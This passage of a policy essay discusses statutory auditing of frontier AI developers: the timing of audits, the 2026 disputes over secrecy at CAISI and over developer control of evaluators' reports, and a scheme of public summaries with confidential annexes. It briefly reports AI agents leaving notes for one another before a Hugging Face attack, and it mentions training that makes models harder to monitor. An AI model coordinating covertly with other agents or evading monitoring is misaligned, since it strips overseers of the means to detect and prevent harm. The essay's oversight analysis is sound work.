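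The lottery gave a Brazilian municipality only about a 1% chance of selection in each draw, while an AI auditor could examine all five or so frontier developers every year. A legislature could then do little to make audits more likely, but it could increase the penalty for a bad result. Avis and colleagues estimate that increasing the legal costs of corruption by 10% would have reduced corruption by about 9.8%. That estimate is for mayors, and nobody has measured the equivalent for AI companies.

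AI developers could face legal consequences from a regulator using the penalties in the House bills, or from a consumer protection agency that treats a false safety claim as deception. If neither used the auditor's findings, publicity would be the only remaining pressure, and the evidence from Brazil gives little reason to expect publicity alone to restrain a company racing its competitors.

### When the report comes too late

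SAIs work slowly compared with the pace of AI development. GAO's implementation rate counts recommendations that agencies act on within five years, while a developer releases several models a year. If a developer released a dangerous model in March and someone used it in an attack in May, an audit report published in October would be too late to prevent the attack. If the developer had let people download the weights, it would also be too late to withdraw the model.

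Some dangers develop slowly enough for auditors to find them. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, cites an account of a talk in which OpenAI's researchers traced the Hugging Face attack back to early May, when the agents began leaving notes for one another. Auditors who sampled the logs in June might have found the notes weeks before the attack in July. But they might also have misread the notes, as OpenAI's engineers misread the unusual traffic they noticed in May.

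Auditors can gain time by starting their tests before training ends. Developers save intermediate copies of a model, and an auditor with statutory access could test them months before release. For the US government's voluntary reviews, officials reportedly told companies to submit models as close to release as possible, and no more than 30 days before it. By then the company has paid for the training and may have promised the model to customers. But a model can gain new abilities after an intermediate copy is saved, so the auditor would have to test the finished version too.

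Outside experts have also asked for better access. A September 2026 letter backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton set conditions for placing independent evaluators inside OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026).

Auditors who find an urgent danger should report it immediately, before the audit is finished. A law could give them 24 hours to send the evidence to a regulator with the power to delay a release, and to tell the company and the responsible committee. GAO already delivers some findings without publishing them, by briefing congressional defence committees orally on highly classified weapons programmes. GAO says the Defense Department acted on its assessment of one programme's cost and schedule risks, saving about $4 billion between 2024 and 2028. The committees influence the department's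 budget, which probably made the briefing harder to ignore. An AI auditor's warning would have similar force only if the regulator were willing to use its powers.

The law could also require the AI developer to answer in public. US agency heads have 180 days to tell Congress in writing what they have done about a GAO recommendation. A developer could have 14 days, and would have to answer before releasing the model. Its chief executive would either accept each finding and give a date for fixing it, or reject it and explain why.

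A developer could reject every finding and release the model anyway. But its executives' written response would show that they knew about the danger, and a court could read it after an accident. The prospect of a lawsuit might deter them more than the report itself. It would deter them less if they thought an accident was unlikely, or if the damage would be more than any company could pay for.

### The disputes over publication in 2026

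Publicity also depends on what the auditor is allowed to publish. In 2026, both the US government and leading developers tried to limit what the public learned from reviews of AI models.

In June, Trump administration officials reportedly told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out a new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* attributes the story to unnamed sources cited by the Wall Street Journal. The Journal linked the order to growing concern that people could use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI could still test models and share results within the government. Some officials thought the executive order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

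In August, the White House finished its framework for reviewing models before release but decided not to publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reports that only the participating companies would receive the details. The executive order had already classified the process for measuring models' hacking abilities, and now the public also could not learn which models the framework covered or which "trusted partners" would get early access. Nolan reports that some terms in the framework, such as "national-security risk", had no clear definition.

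Critics from different political camps objected. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, argued that oversight belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned". More than two dozen organisations, from Americans for Prosperity to Public Citizen, asked the White House to release the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). They warned that secrecy would reduce public trust and could entrench the largest developers, because smaller companies did not know the rules. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act.

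By November CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. If the White House can both direct the testers and decide what they publish, the public cannot tell whether it withheld a finding for security or for political convenience.

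Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks. Anthropic's chief executive had said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), a summary of the Reuters story, Anthropic acknowledged approving reports by new evaluators, and OpenAI defended its cuts as protection for confidential information.

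The companies worried that evaluators working inside their offices could take secrets to competitors. The measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. Monitoring the evaluators could make employees afraid to speak. The bar on working at two developers seems reasonable for a private evaluator, but a public auditor would have to work at several to compare them. A legal duty of secrecy, with prison for leaks, would protect the companies without either restriction.

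### What should stay secret

An auditor has good reasons to keep some findings secret. A report that described how to get past a model's safeguards would help anyone trying to do so. If the auditor published its test questions, developers could train their models to pass the tests. Trade secrets can also be information that readers need. A person with knowledge of past dealings with the developers told Reuters that valuable intellectual property can overlap with the evidence on a model's risks, which leads to arguments and redactions.

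These reasons justify withholding details, but not hiding the rules of a review. Knowing who decides, which models the review covers and how long it takes would not help a terrorist. Publishing a threshold could let a developer stay just below it, but companies need to know the rules to comply with them, and the House bills state their thresholds in the text.

The Brazilian results support both publication and confidential reporting. Police and prosecutors can act on a report that the public never reads, so a confidential report could still create legal risk. But municipalities learned from their neighbours' audits when local media covered them, and voters reacted more strongly to audits where there was a radio station. If the auditor reported a developer's failings only to the regulator, competitors could not learn from them, and outsiders could not see whether the regulator had acted.

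### Public summaries and confidential annexes

SAIs have long had to report on secret programmes. GAO gives classified reports to members and staff of Congress who are entitled to see them, and often publishes a version without the sensitive parts. For some of the most secret programmes, it gives only oral briefings. Germany's Bundesrechnungshof reports on the secret budgets of the intelligence services to a small confidential committee of parliament.

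An AI auditor could divide its findings in a similar way.

| Finding | Public summary | Confidential annex |
|---|---|---|
| The company skipped two required tests | The whole finding, with dates and the company's reply | Nothing |
| A filter fails against one kind of attack | How often it fails and whether the company has repaired it | The attack |
| A model gives useful help with a weapon | Which model does so and how serious the danger is | The questions and the model's answers |
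| A training method makes the model harder to monitor | The effect on monitoring | The method |

If the developer has not yet repaired a weakness, even the summary might attract attackers. The auditor could delay that part of the summary for up to 90 days but tell the regulator and the committee immediately. After 90 days it would publish the finding without describing the attack. Without a deadline, the developer could keep the finding secret by never repairing the weakness.

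The hardest question is who decides what to cut from a report before it is published. When GAO audits a secret programme, the agency that classified the information has a say in what GAO can publish. An AI developer should not have the same power over trade secrets, because it could label an embarrassing finding commercially sensitive. The developer could propose cuts and give reasons, but the auditor would decide, and the developer could ask a court for a quick ruling before publication. Government officials would still decide what to classify.

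The public version should mark every cut and give a general reason for it, such as "security" or "trade secret". It should also state whether the missing material supports or weakens the published conclusion. Readers would still have to trust the auditor on that point, but committee members with access to the annex could check it. Some of those members should come from the opposition, because members of the governing party may have less reason to complain about a misleading summary.
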